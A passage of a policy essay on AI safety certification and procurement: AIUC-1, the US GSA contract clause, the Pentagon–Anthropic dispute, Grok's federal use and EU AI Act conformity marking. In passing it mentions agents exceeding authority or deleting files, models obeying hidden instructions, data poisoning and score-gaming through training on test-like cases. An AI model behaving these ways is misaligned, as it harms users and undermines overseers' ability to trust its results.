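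AIUC gives the example of an agent that might issue an unauthorised refund. The vendor has to show that the agent can use only approved payment tools, that its transactions are limited in size or frequency, and that every call is logged. A tester then tries to make the agent exceed its authority. The customer receives the findings and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

However, human approval of the refund is a supplementary control, which a vendor can leave out. AIUC also lists five entire requirements as optional: flagging risky output for human review, monitoring the agent across risk categories, giving users a way to intervene in real time (including by pausing or stopping the agent), running a quality management system, and keeping documents such as model cards (summaries of a model's properties and limits). A vendor's failure plan may still include a way to freeze the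 system, but customers can't assume that a certified product will let them stop an agent that is deleting files.

According to Resilient Cyber's description of an earlier version of the standard, every requirement under data and privacy, reliability, and society is mandatory. Mandatory requirements can still be easy to meet. Seven of the fifteen accountability requirements begin with an instruction to document something, such as where the vendor processes data or which laws apply. Aguardic, a vendor that writes about compliance with the standard, separates requirements that software can enforce from those that need only the right documents and processes.

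The society domain also relies mainly on documents. The requirement is worded "implement or document", and the core evidence is test results from the company that developed the underlying model. Monitoring an agent's conversations for signs of weapons development is optional. A vendor that builds an accounting agent on another company's model can therefore meet the requirement by filing the developer's report.

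This arrangement makes sense because the model developer is in the best position to prevent such misuse, and an accounting software company has no biologists to repeat the tests. But every vendor that uses the same model can submit the same report, so meeting the requirement doesn't distinguish a careful vendor from a careless one. The developer's tests also can't show what happens after a vendor adds tools or changes the instructions. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that an assessment limited to the underlying model cannot establish whether a particular deployment has appropriate controls. Resilient Cyber calls this domain one of the more aspirational parts of the standard, because most companies struggle to manage even their own risks.

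None of the 51 requirements limits the rate of hallucinations or unauthorised actions. Both invented models in the earlier cost example could therefore hold the certificate, although A takes nearly four times as many unsafe actions as B. To compare them, a buyer would need the test results behind the certificate.

### Who chooses, tests and insures

The most detailed criticism comes from *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, by the cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser. Zeltser first objects that the vendor decides what to certify. The standard does not define "AI agent", so a vendor can choose which product, tools and data connections the audit covers. The vendor might certify a version that only answers questions and then sell one that can also change records. Zeltser advises buyers to check which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit included, and to be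 suspicious of a report that refers only to "the agent".

A well-defined scope can also go out of date. AIUC lists changes that should lead a bank to reassess an agent, including a new model version, new tools, wider permissions and different data sources. A vendor could make any of these changes the week after a test and not be tested again for nearly three months. Zeltser suggests asking for the latest quarterly results, since the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

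The vendor also chooses its auditor. Audit firms compete for repeat business, and Zeltser says that promises of "fast and easy" audits have already threatened the credibility of SOC reports. The number of auditors is growing. Schellman was the first, and Sensiba (2026) announced its full accreditation in November. More auditors can shorten the wait for certification, but they also give a vendor more chances to find a lenient one. AIUC limits this risk by running the technical tests itself and reviewing the evidence, so a lenient auditor can't issue a certificate alone.

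That safeguard gives AIUC more power, which is Zeltser's main worry. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. Because it earns money from certificates, it has a reason to issue more of them. Zeltser compares this with credit ratings, where companies pay the agencies that rate them, an arrangement that contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

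AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to certify strictly, because AIUC would directly bear losses on certified agents. This is a real difference from the rating agencies, which did not insure the bonds they rated. The incentive works best for failures that are fairly common and cost less than the policy's limit. If careless certification leads to a run of $50,000 data leaks, the insurer pays for them and soon becomes stricter.

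The incentive is weaker for severe harms. In the earlier example of a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a $100 million accident, an insurer whose policy pays at most $10 million gains only a tenth of the benefit of preventing the accident. The incentive also disappears if a certified vendor buys no insurance, and it shrinks if a partner insurer bears most of the losses. Fortune reported in 2025 that AIUC was working with insurance partners, but did not report how AIUC and its partners would share the losses.

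An insurer that covers 1,000 such agents can expect about one accident a year, so it will learn the true accident rate much sooner than any vendor it insures. But this assumes that the accidents are independent. If hundreds of the agents run on the same model, one fault could cause hundreds of claims at once, after years in which the premiums seemed more than enough to cover them. AIUC urges regulators to monitor how many institutions depend on a common model or agent platform.

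Zeltser also argues that documents alone can satisfy the requirements in the safety and society domains. That is true of society, but three of the twelve safety requirements call for third-party tests every three months, covering harmful output, output outside the agent's intended subject, and other risks the vendor has identified. The remaining objection is that people have to judge what counts as harmful. Resilient Cyber supports the standard but is least excited about the safety domain for the same reason, finding it opaque and subjective.

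AIUC makes modest claims for certificates in its response to regulators. It discloses a commercial interest and states that certification should never replace an institution's own judgement. It also warns that relying on a few assurance providers can create "correlated false confidence", a risk that would apply to a market dominated by AIUC-1.

In October 2026, the AICPA, the American accountants' body that governs SOC 2, joined AIUC in offering a certification. The two describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents, according to *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026). The partnership may partly answer Zeltser's criticism that AIUC-1 rested on AIUC's authority alone. But as a partner, the AICPA has some interest in the certification's success, so it is not in the position of an outside supervisor.

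### Whether labels change what companies buy

Labels can skew purchasing only if buyers act on them. The best evidence that they might comes from experiments with the general public. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and surveyed a census-representative sample of 302. A label showing that an AI system had passed an audit raised people's trust in the system and their willingness to use it. The effect was larger in high-stakes situations.

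In the interviews, people thought a certificate could ease their worries about privacy and data protection, but found it less convincing as evidence that the AI performed well. If company buyers think the same way, a broad certificate may reassure them more about data leakage than about factual error, regardless of what the auditors tested.

*In Seal We Trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), a later experiment, found a weaker effect. Seals generally did not change people's trust in an AI system, although trust did rise among participants who trusted the institution behind the seal. If that holds for businesses, the AICPA's name could increase sales more than an extra requirement in the standard would. Participants also wanted independent verification more than any other kind of seal but understood it least, which is a problem for anyone hoping that buyers will read the scope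 of an audit.

Neither experiment involved a company buying software. Members of the public answering a survey spend no money and have no legal department, while a company may run a trial, negotiate a contract and ask for the full audit report, so professional buyers could rely on labels less than the public does. They could also rely on them more, because a purchasing manager may have to justify a choice to a superior and a certificate makes that easier.

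The commercial evidence is mostly about sellers. In November 2026 the accounting software company BlackLine announced that it was the first "agentic financial operations platform" to earn AIUC-1 certification (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). Vendors don't usually pay for audits and publicise them unless they expect customers to care. The consortium behind the standard includes JP Morgan, Salesforce and Oracle, which suggests interest among large companies. But Zeltser wrote that the clearest reason to seek certification "would be buyers asking for it", which suggests that demand is still uncertain.

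Microsoft's announcement likewise shows how the company wants customers to use its ranking, but gives no figures on which models they chose. Microsoft could find out fairly easily by showing the safety ranking to a random half of new customers, then comparing which models the two groups deployed and how often each group later reported leaks, errors or unsafe actions. A difference in deployments would show that the ranking influences choices, but Microsoft would need the failure reports to tell whether it leads customers to choose worse models, as the charge of skewed purchasing implies.

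## What governments buy: the US federal contract clause and the Grok dispute

Companies mostly choose among rankings and certificates designed by others, but the US federal government buys enough software to write its own terms. On 19 October 2026, a standard contract clause for AI took effect at the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchasing agreements for other federal agencies. The clause lets the government test a model for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses. A single sentence of the clause therefore covers several kinds of failure, including a political one.

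### From an executive order to a contract

The clause began with the White House's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* of 23 July 2025. Agencies may buy only large language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and admit uncertainty when the evidence is incomplete or conflicting. The second, ideological neutrality, bars them from slanting replies towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless users ask for them or can readily see them.

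The White House combines the two on the grounds that ideology makes models inaccurate. Its examples include an image model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders, much like Gemini's pictures of German soldiers, so the argument has some evidence behind it. But inaccuracy and slant also occur separately. A wrong answer about annual leave isn't political, and a model can favour one party by mentioning only the true facts that suit it. An agency told that a model is "biased" therefore still doesn't know whether its answers are wrong.

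The director of the White House budget office turned the order into instructions that December. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies to ask every vendor for four things:

- an acceptable use policy, which lists permitted and forbidden uses
- a model, system or data card, which summarises training, known risks and test scores
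- guides for users
- a way to report output that breaks the principles, for which a general inbox is enough

A vendor that already publishes such material can comply without running any new tests. Agencies may ask for more, including bias test results, accuracy scores and the kinds of output that filters block. Hickok (2026) criticised the memo in Lawfare for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

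Vought writes in a footnote that the relative importance of the two principles depends on how a tool is used, and that truth-seeking will probably matter more than neutrality for one that summarises cybersecurity incidents. The memo exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the principles to them where practicable.

### Three versions of the clause

GSA needed three attempts to write the contract language. The March 2026 draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have let agencies use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing requests because of a vendor's discretionary policies, though vendors would not have had to retrain their models. Yet the same draft required vendors to report any weakening of "safety guardrails". One paragraph could therefore have treated a content filter as a safeguard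 to maintain even if another required the vendor to switch it off. This conflict matters because a filter, rather than the model, can cause most of a system's refusals.

*GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) compares the March draft with the one GSA published in June. GSA dropped both the "any lawful purpose" licence and the ban on refusals, but it tightened the rule on the Unbiased AI Principles. Contractors would now have to ensure compliance, whereas the March draft required only "commercial efforts" to ensure it. No contractor can promise compliance, because every current language model makes some factual errors.

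GSA gave way on this point in the final text, as Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports.

| Term | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | AI that contractors supply or use on a GSA contract | Language models that process government data, with some exceptions | AI that the government is buying; most internal tools of contractors are exempt |
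| Truthfulness | "Commercial efforts" to follow the principles | Must follow the principles | "Reasonable efforts" to make the model answer factually |
| Neutrality | Named DEI as an example of dogma | Banned "ideological dogma" in general | No ban, but the government may test for "unsolicited ideological content" |
| Suspension | Until the contractor fixes performance issues | Same | "At any time" |
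| Contractor's share of the cost of removing a system after termination for cause | Reasonable costs, without a cap | Contracting officer sets a cap | At most 25% of the affected order |

The last row limits a contractor's liability for these costs to $500,000 on a $2 million order. GSA issued the final text as a class deviation, a departure from its normal regulations that can take effect before formal rulemaking, so the wording may change again.

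### Precise about data, vague about the rest

The March draft defined twelve terms, including data inputs, data outputs and custom developments, but not bias, truthfulness or safety. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, lists the definitions GSA added later: three concern open models, one concerns subcontractors, and one covers "Government Usage Context". This last term means records created by the government's use of a model that reveal how the government works. For example, a log of questions about a single company could expose an investigation even if no individual question was secret.

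The rules for handling data are just as detailed. When a contract ends, the contractor must permanently delete the government's data and document the deletion in writing. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) quotes the items the clause names, "fine-tuned model weights, embeddings, indexes, and caches", along with copies and backups. Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent pieces of text, and a less detailed contract would probably omit them. A contracting officer can go through such a list and see whether anything is missing.

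| Failure | What the final clause provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Factual error | Reasonable efforts at accuracy; notice when truthfulness gets worse | How many errors are acceptable |
| Offensive content | Notice of weaker guardrails; tests for "safety" | Which content counts |
| Data leakage | Definitions, limits on access, named items to delete, written proof | Comparatively little |
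| Unsafe action | A summary of an agent's recorded steps, with an audit trail | Which actions an agent must never take |
| Severe but rare harm | Possible tests under "safety" or "other factors" | Whether anyone will run them |

Some of this imbalance is reasonable. GSA's main aim was to protect government data, and from June the clause's title reflected that. Deletion is also easier to specify than truthfulness, because a file either still exists or doesn't. But an agency could be more exact about factual error, for instance by allowing at most 10 wrong answers to 500 questions from its staff handbook.

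The clause protects data more strongly than it protects against failures by agents. Contractors must supply a summary of intermediate actions, the sources retrieved and any access by human reviewers, as far as the system records them. If an agent deleted a customer database, the summary might help investigators find out how, but it would not have prevented the deletion. GSA sensibly adds that the record is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning".

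The reporting rule separates the failures better than the testing rule does, because any one of them can trigger a report. A contractor has seven days to report a change that materially increases bias, weakens guardrails or behavioural limits, makes the output less truthful or makes the system perform worse. Suppose an update cuts an assistant's wrong answers from 4% to 3% but doubles the share of hidden instructions it obeys. A composite score might rise, but the contractor would still have to report the second effect if it was material. The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and any negative effects.

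What counts as material is less clear. Suppose a contractor sends 1,000 test prompts before and after an update, and the number of replies that break a guardrail rises from 10 to 20. The rate has doubled, but the difference falls just short of statistical significance at the usual 95% level, so one contractor might report it while another might attribute it to chance. The seven days also start only when the contractor identifies the change, so a company that rarely tests its model will have less to report.

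The government can run its own automated tests on the system. Unlike the tests behind Microsoft's ranking, these cover the system as employees use it, including its filters. When a contractor replaces a model, it must also make reasonable efforts to give the government access to both versions for 30 days, or 15 for a minor update. Zava recommends that private companies copy these terms, but points out that the overlap is no use to a buyer without its own tests.

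### What contractors objected to

GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft, and many concerned control. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that the software company Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule and called it irrational to hold a platform company responsible for everything that another company's model does. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, which represents contractors, argued that a company that merely operates someone else's model cannot guarantee its neutrality. The PSC (2026), another contractors' group, said the duties that the draft would have passed on to developers of open-weight models were unworkable. Such a developer publishes a model's parameters for anyone to download and may never deal with the government.

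Nvidia suggested that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship," and GSA largely adopted this principle. The final clause passes duties down to a subcontractor only if that company handles government data. This rule suits data leakage better than factual error. A company that never receives a file can't leak it. But the developer is best placed to make a model more truthful, and it may now have no duty under the clause if it never touches government data. The main contractor remains responsible for the model's answers, though it often can't change them.

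The March draft also did not require GSA to disclose the benchmarks or methods it would use to test contractors' AI. Pullin and colleagues note that the June draft required disclosure only when the government gave biased AI as its reason for acting against a contractor, so a company might not learn what counted as "biased" until after it had failed.

A good argument for keeping test questions secret is that training on similar cases can raise a score without improving behaviour elsewhere, as Anthropic's experiments showed. MLCommons keeps its official prompts private but publishes its hazards and grade boundaries. GSA could likewise publish its standards without revealing its questions, so that a contractor would at least know whether "safety" meant refusing more requests or fewer.

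The case for broad discretion is stronger for new risks and emergencies. A fixed list of tests soon goes out of date, as Singapore's did when companies began to use agents. If a system is leaking files, an agency needs to stop using it that day, because a long argument over whether the leak meets a definition would expose more people. A buyer can also stop using most products whenever it likes, so the power to suspend is less unusual than it sounds.

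The same discretion allows political misuse. *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) reports that Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports tests for bias but worries that officials could call any content they dislike "ideological". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the shorter final text leaves less room for this than the drafts did. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law expert, greeted the removal of most references to the Unbiased AI Principles with "Hallelujah" and said the changes reflected how unworkable the requirement was. Contractors must still provide documents about the principles on request.

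These critics are talking about the word "ideological", but "safety" has the same problem. An agency could suspend a model because it leaked files, insulted someone or declined a request an official wanted carried out, and give "safety" as the reason each time. If the agency had to name the failure, it could still act quickly, and its decision would be easier to challenge.

### The Pentagon's separate rules

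A day after GSA's clause took effect, the Pentagon issued guidance that brought back the language GSA had mostly removed. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes a 20 October memo from John Tenaglia, who directs the department's contracting policy. Compliance with the White House's two principles is mandatory, but buyers can adapt the memo's templates to the context and risk of each purchase. One template helps buyers decide which documents to request, another lists what vendors should submit, and a third supplies contract terms.

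Adapting the terms to the purchase is sensible, because a chatbot that answers questions about travel expenses doesn't need the same evidence as a system that analyses intelligence. But the templates are about truth-seeking and neutrality, so buyers need separate terms for data leaks and unsafe actions.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also issued an order in January, quoted in R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, to establish benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days and make them a primary criterion for purchases. He wanted "any lawful use" terms in every AI contract within 180 days, and models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. The same page quotes an objection that 90 days was unrealistic for such a difficult measurement problem.

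### Safety as a limit on use

The demand for "any lawful use" led to a dispute with Anthropic in which "safety" meant something different again. According to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, the Pentagon reportedly gave the company an ultimatum to allow its model to be used for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to remove two limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, and the Trump administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology. Soon afterwards, GSA published its March draft with nearly the same "any lawful" wording.

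A limit on use restricts what the customer may do, while a failure mode is something the system does wrong. The two are sometimes connected, since unreliability is a good reason to keep a model away from weapons. But a surveillance system could identify every person correctly, leak nothing and follow every instruction, and still break Anthropic's limit, so no benchmark result could have settled the disagreement. An official who read that Anthropic had refused to give up its "safety" terms might reasonably, but wrongly, have thought the dispute was about hallucinations or data leaks.

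Other companies faced the same choice. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, xAI agreed to let its models be used in all lawful scenarios, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company hoped to work on classified systems with the same guardrails as Anthropic. The report adds that the military had until recently relied more on Claude than on Grok.

### Grok in government

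Grok produced antisemitic posts in July 2025. That same month, the Pentagon's AI office gave xAI a contract worth up to $200 million, as it did Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Two sources told Wired they believed GSA had dropped an earlier Grok deal because of the posts, according to the trade news site FedScoop. In September, however, GSA announced an agreement that made Grok available to federal agencies for 42 cents per agency.

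GSA staff still had doubts. In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported on internal warnings about Grok. Public Citizen's *Federal Officials Are Right to Warn About Grok Safety* summarises the report, saying that officials considered the model overly compliant, easy to manipulate and possibly out of line with government ethics standards. Public Citizen is a campaign group that wants the government to bar Grok, but Futurism gives a similar summary and adds that officials thought Grok was unusually vulnerable to data poisoning, in which someone plants false or harmful material in the data a model learns from. Grok was also missing from USAi, GSA's platform for trying out AI models, though that alone doesn't show which of these concerns mattered.

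That same month, the Pentagon agreed to allow Grok in classified systems. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Hegseth about the risks and pointed out that hundreds of thousands of supposedly private Grok conversations had appeared on Google the year before. In a press release about the letter, her office (2026) grouped manipulation, offensive content and leaked conversations as "serious safety concerns".

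These concerns are easier to assess separately.

| Concern | Failure mode | Decision it may have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Antisemitic posts | Offensive content | GSA reportedly dropped a first deal, but signed one in September |
| Private conversations on Google | Data leakage | None reported |
| Too compliant and easy to manipulate | A weakness that can cause all four failures | None reported; the Pentagon approved classified use |
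| Data poisoning | A method of attack, which can cause factual errors and unsafe actions | None reported |
| Conflict with government ethics standards | Too vague to assign | None reported |

Offensive content had the clearest effect on a purchase, and the effect lasted about two months. It is also the concern that matters least on a classified network, where the public can't see Grok's replies. The leaked conversations are more relevant, but they came from a consumer service. Search engines can't reach a classified network, so the larger risk there is that Grok shows a document to a colleague without the right clearance. The posts and the Google results don't show whether Grok would do this, so someone would have to test it directly.

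Excessive compliance is probably the most serious item in the table. An assistant that agrees too readily may confirm an analyst's mistake, reveal a file to someone who gives a plausible reason, or obey instructions hidden in a document. GSA's staff counted this as a safety problem, but under Hegseth's order it could look like an advantage, since a model that rarely refuses could appeal to a department that wants no vendor restrictions on lawful use. The two views can be reconciled, because the Pentagon wants the model to obey its own officers, not whoever wrote the document they are reading.

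### Why few agencies used it

In May 2026, Reuters' *Grok falls flat in Washington, undercutting SpaceX's AI growth story* counted the vendors named in the government's 2025 inventory of AI uses. Of more than 400 examples, 234 involved OpenAI's models, 33 Google's, 26 Anthropic's and 3 xAI's.

The figures support little more than a guess about whether the safety warnings put agencies off Grok. Grok became available only in September of the year the inventory covers. Many entries name no vendor, and the inventory excludes the Pentagon. OpenAI's total includes Microsoft Copilot, which runs on its models and which agencies could add to office software they already had. Agencies seem to have given more weight to a product's familiarity than to its reputation for safety, since Anthropic, which had no scandal like Grok's, had 26 examples, far closer to Grok's 3 than to OpenAI's 234.

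Performance is another explanation. A Pentagon source told Reuters that engineers at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, preferred Claude or Gemini partly because Grok was "just not the best model out there". In April xAI lost a bid at the Department of Veterans Affairs, and a person familiar with the matter said the chatbot hadn't met the department's requirements. Reuters does not list those requirements, which could have included safety. Grok was also unpopular outside government. Netskope, which monitors corporate internet traffic, found that its share of business users had fallen from 5 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000.

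Grok's price of 42 cents put it within reach of many agencies, but it doesn't explain why so few used it. At that price, hardly any official would need to weigh its risks against its cost, and its competitors were almost free too. Politics better explains Grok's access to government. Elon Musk lobbied for federal use of Grok, and the Department of Government Efficiency, which he had led, told Homeland Security officials to use it before their department had approved it. For the classified network, the most obvious difference between xAI and Anthropic was that xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms. Accepting them did not make xAI the only supplier, since seven companies had deployed models there by May.

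The Grok case is weak evidence that a safety label skews purchasing, because no one gave Grok a single score that misled buyers, and the Pentagon went ahead despite fairly specific warnings. Separate results for leakage, manipulation and offensive content might not have changed the Pentagon's decision, but they would have made it harder to approve the system without saying which risks it had accepted and why. GSA publicly promises that every tool meets "the highest standards of security, reliability, and trustworthiness", but doesn't say which failure would be bad enough to stop a purchase.

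Staff preferences are a poor substitute for that test. Employees who try several chatbots soon notice which one writes the best code, but they are unlikely to discover which one will follow a hidden instruction or reveal a restricted file. If the next version of Grok were the best model, many more employees might use it even if it still had the weaknesses that GSA's officials described.

The new clause would have helped with some of Grok's problems. A notice within seven days could have arrived long after the July 2025 posts, but an agency could have suspended Grok immediately. GSA could also have tested how easily its own version could be manipulated. But xAI's $200 million contract came from the Pentagon's AI office, and the White House's instructions exempt national security systems. The rules were least certain to apply on classified networks, where a leak could do the most damage.

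## How grouped requirements become compliance checklists

GSA's clause leaves officials to decide what "safety" means when they test a model. A compliance checklist leaves them less to decide, because someone has already divided the broad aim into items that an assessor can tick. Suppose a law requires a company's software for ranking job applicants to be suitably accurate. The company gets from that aim to a pass in four steps:

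- A standards body writes a technical standard, which might tell providers to choose a measure of accuracy and set a threshold before testing.
- The company turns this into a control, such as a rule that a named employee tests every new version.
- The employee produces evidence, usually a dated and signed report.
- An assessor, who may work for the same company, checks that the rule and the report exist and agree with each other.

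The law applies to the software, but the assessor has mostly examined paperwork. If the company set its threshold too low, the software can reject good applicants every day and still pass the assessment. Assessors rely on documents because one person can read 40 of them in a week, while ruling out a rare failure can take hundreds of thousands of test tasks.

Every item on a checklist also counts the same. Suppose a list of 40 items includes a contact address for complaints and a way to stop the software. A company missing only one of these has completed 39 items, whichever one it is. Even if the company needs all 40 before it can sell, the list affects how it spends its money. Suppose it has already passed the item on testing, and another $60,000 of tests would halve the chance that the software deletes applicants' files. The assessor would give it no credit for those tests, while a missing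 document that costs $2,000 to write keeps it off the market. The company will write the document first and may never pay for the tests.

### Many articles, one mark

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include recruitment and credit-scoring software, and AI safety components in products such as medical devices. The office assistant isn't high-risk when it answers questions about leave, but it could be if the company used it to rank job applicants. The Act sets out the requirements for high-risk systems in separate articles.

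| Articles | What the provider must do | Failures they mainly concern |
|---|---|---|
| 9: risk management | Identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | Any |
| 10: data | Use suitable, representative data and examine it for bias | Factual error; biased decisions |
| 11 to 13: documents, logs and instructions | Describe the system, record what it does and explain its limits to customers | Any, mostly by helping people investigate |
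| 14: human oversight | Let a person monitor, override and stop the system | Unsafe action; factual error |
| 15: accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reach an appropriate level of each | Factual error; data leakage through attacks |

A provider must meet all of these requirements. Under Article 9, it must judge the remaining risk acceptable for each hazard and for the system overall. The Act also requires a way to interrupt the system, which the AIUC-1 certificate leaves optional.

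The provider then signs one declaration of conformity and applies one CE mark, the sign that a product meets EU rules and may be sold throughout the single market. The mark is the same whether the system barely met Article 15 or far exceeded it. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it, but a purchasing manager who looks only for the mark will miss this information.

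No article in the high-risk requirements is specifically about offensive content. In July 2026, however, lawmakers directly addressed one severe form of it in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers a general image generator if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards.

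### Later dates and unfinished standards

The same regulation postponed the high-risk requirements. Those for the uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, will apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Those for AI in regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028. The European Union blamed late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

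Some systems will be exempt from the requirements for longer. A provider that lawfully sells one unit before the relevant cut-off date can generally keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting them, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A buyer in 2029 could therefore be choosing between a new system that has passed the assessment and an older one that never had to be assessed.

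Harmonised standards, those the European Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal, give providers a legal advantage. If a system follows one, authorities presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. The Commission explains this presumption for Articles 9 to 15 in its request for the standards. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission checks each finished standard against the Act before listing it.

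The first standard written to support the Act, EN 18286, gives requirements for setting up and maintaining a quality management system in any sector, according to *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) from CEN-CENELEC, the two European bodies that write most such standards. Digital Policy Alert reports that it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026. A company needs such a system to find and correct its mistakes, but a company with a good one can still sell inaccurate software.

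Standards that deal more directly with the failures are taking longer. Drafts of CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) went out for comment in May. The framework's first part is about logging. A logging standard can help investigators work out why an agent deleted a database, but "trustworthiness" in the title could lead a buyer to expect much more. According to a factsheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, 18 AI standards have been published and 35 are in development.

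To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 to skip the final vote on some drafts if the consultation went well. They will address consultation comments on those drafts in the next version, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). If a commenter notices that a draft has no test for leaked files, the first version could still become the route to a CE mark without adding one. A group that had questioned the Commission about transparency and the range of experts on the committee has also complained to the European Ombudsman about the process.

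### Turning the law into benchmarks

*COMPL-AI Framework* (2024) had already translated the Act's legal requirements into technical ones and then looked for existing benchmarks to measure each of them in large language models. The resulting suite has about 27 benchmarks, according to the summary in *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024), and the researchers ran it on 12 models.

One of the robustness benchmarks is the BoolQ Contrast Set, which contains yes-or-no questions about short passages, edited slightly so that the right answer changes. A model that ignores the edit and repeats its old answer does badly. Another, LLM RuLES, tests whether a model follows simple rules while a user tries to make it break them. These are reasonable measures of two weaknesses, but passing both doesn't establish that a finished product is robust.

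Human agency and oversight was the clearest gap, because the suite has no technical requirement for it and therefore no benchmark. The gap is understandable, since testing a language model's replies doesn't measure whether someone can stop a recruitment system. That depends on the buttons in the product, the person's training and how much time they have. But if a company averaged the benchmark scores and called the result "AI Act compliance", the score would not reflect Article 14's human oversight requirement at all.

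None of the 12 models fully met the requirements, according to the summary. The Act sets no pass mark on any of these benchmarks, and its high-risk rules apply to systems with a particular use, so this result is not a legal finding. *COMPL-AI Framework* attributes some of the shortcomings to the benchmarks and notes that providers might be able to show better compliance by using information they keep private. The models are now two years old, so the missing measurements are more relevant to a buyer than the scores.

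### Who decides that a risk is acceptable

Even a perfect benchmark would not settle how much failure is acceptable. In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023) argue that the Act's drafters confused whether a system's risks are low enough for experts to accept with whether people would be right to trust it. Under the Commission's 2021 proposal, a provider could determine that the risks were acceptable, usually by assessing itself, and the law would then treat the system as trustworthy.

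Laux and colleagues make three main objections to the proposal. First, deciding what is acceptable is a value judgement, and the proposal left most of it to companies that want to sell the system. Second, trustworthiness has to be maintained through continuing checks and accountability, so nobody can establish it permanently before a sale. Third, a label can make people trust a system more without making the system deserve it. Their example is human oversight, which may reassure people even when the human has almost no effect on the outcome. Someone who must approve 500 decisions in an eight-hour day has less than a minute for each, but a checklist could record that a human reviews every decision.

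Laux and colleagues' evidence comes from a review of research on trust in AI in public services. In one Japanese study, people trusted a government chatbot less for questions about parental support than for questions about sorting waste. Neither use was on the high-risk list in the proposed EU AI Act, so the Act's categories may not match what people care about. However, none of the empirical studies in the main review had participants from the EU, and Laux and colleagues warn that the results don't generalise.

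The final Act only partly addresses the objections. Providers must monitor their systems after sale and report serious incidents, so the law does not treat safety as settled on the day of the assessment. The proposal contained similar duties, so the objection that it drew one line before the sale was somewhat overstated. But providers still judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Among the uses listed separately from regulated products, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, currently involve outside assessment bodies.

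Relying on a mark can also be sensible. *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* describes the CE mark as a shortcut for ordinary users, who can't inspect each system and so rely on public authorities to oversee the process. A paper summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute compared two proposed tests for the Act, reducing risks "as far as possible" and reducing them to a "reasonably" acceptable level. It found the second more compatible with promoting trustworthy AI at a proportionate cost. Trustworthiness can therefore include acceptable risk, provided that whoever judges the risk takes proper account of the people it could harm.

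For a buyer, the most useful part of the critique is the question of who judged the system's error rate acceptable. A recruitment company might accept that its software wrongly rejects 3% of qualified applicants, while an employer with few applicants might not. The CE mark conveys the provider's judgement, but the employer needs to know the error rate to make its own.

### China's test questions

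China's national standard for generative AI, which took effect on 1 November 2025, gives much more exact numbers. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English translation as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The Chinese word *anquan* covers both "safety" and "security". The translators mostly chose "safety", although the standard's own English title uses "security".

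The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Its suggested test method calls for at least 50 questions on each risk in the first two groups and 20 on each of the others. These minimums add up to 1,130 questions.

| Group | Risks | Minimum questions | Share of minimums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values", including subversion, separatism, terrorism, obscenity and harmful falsehoods | 8 | 400 | 35% |
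| Discrimination | 9 | 450 | 40% |
| Commercial violations, including breach of copyright and disclosure of trade secrets | 5 | 100 | 9% |
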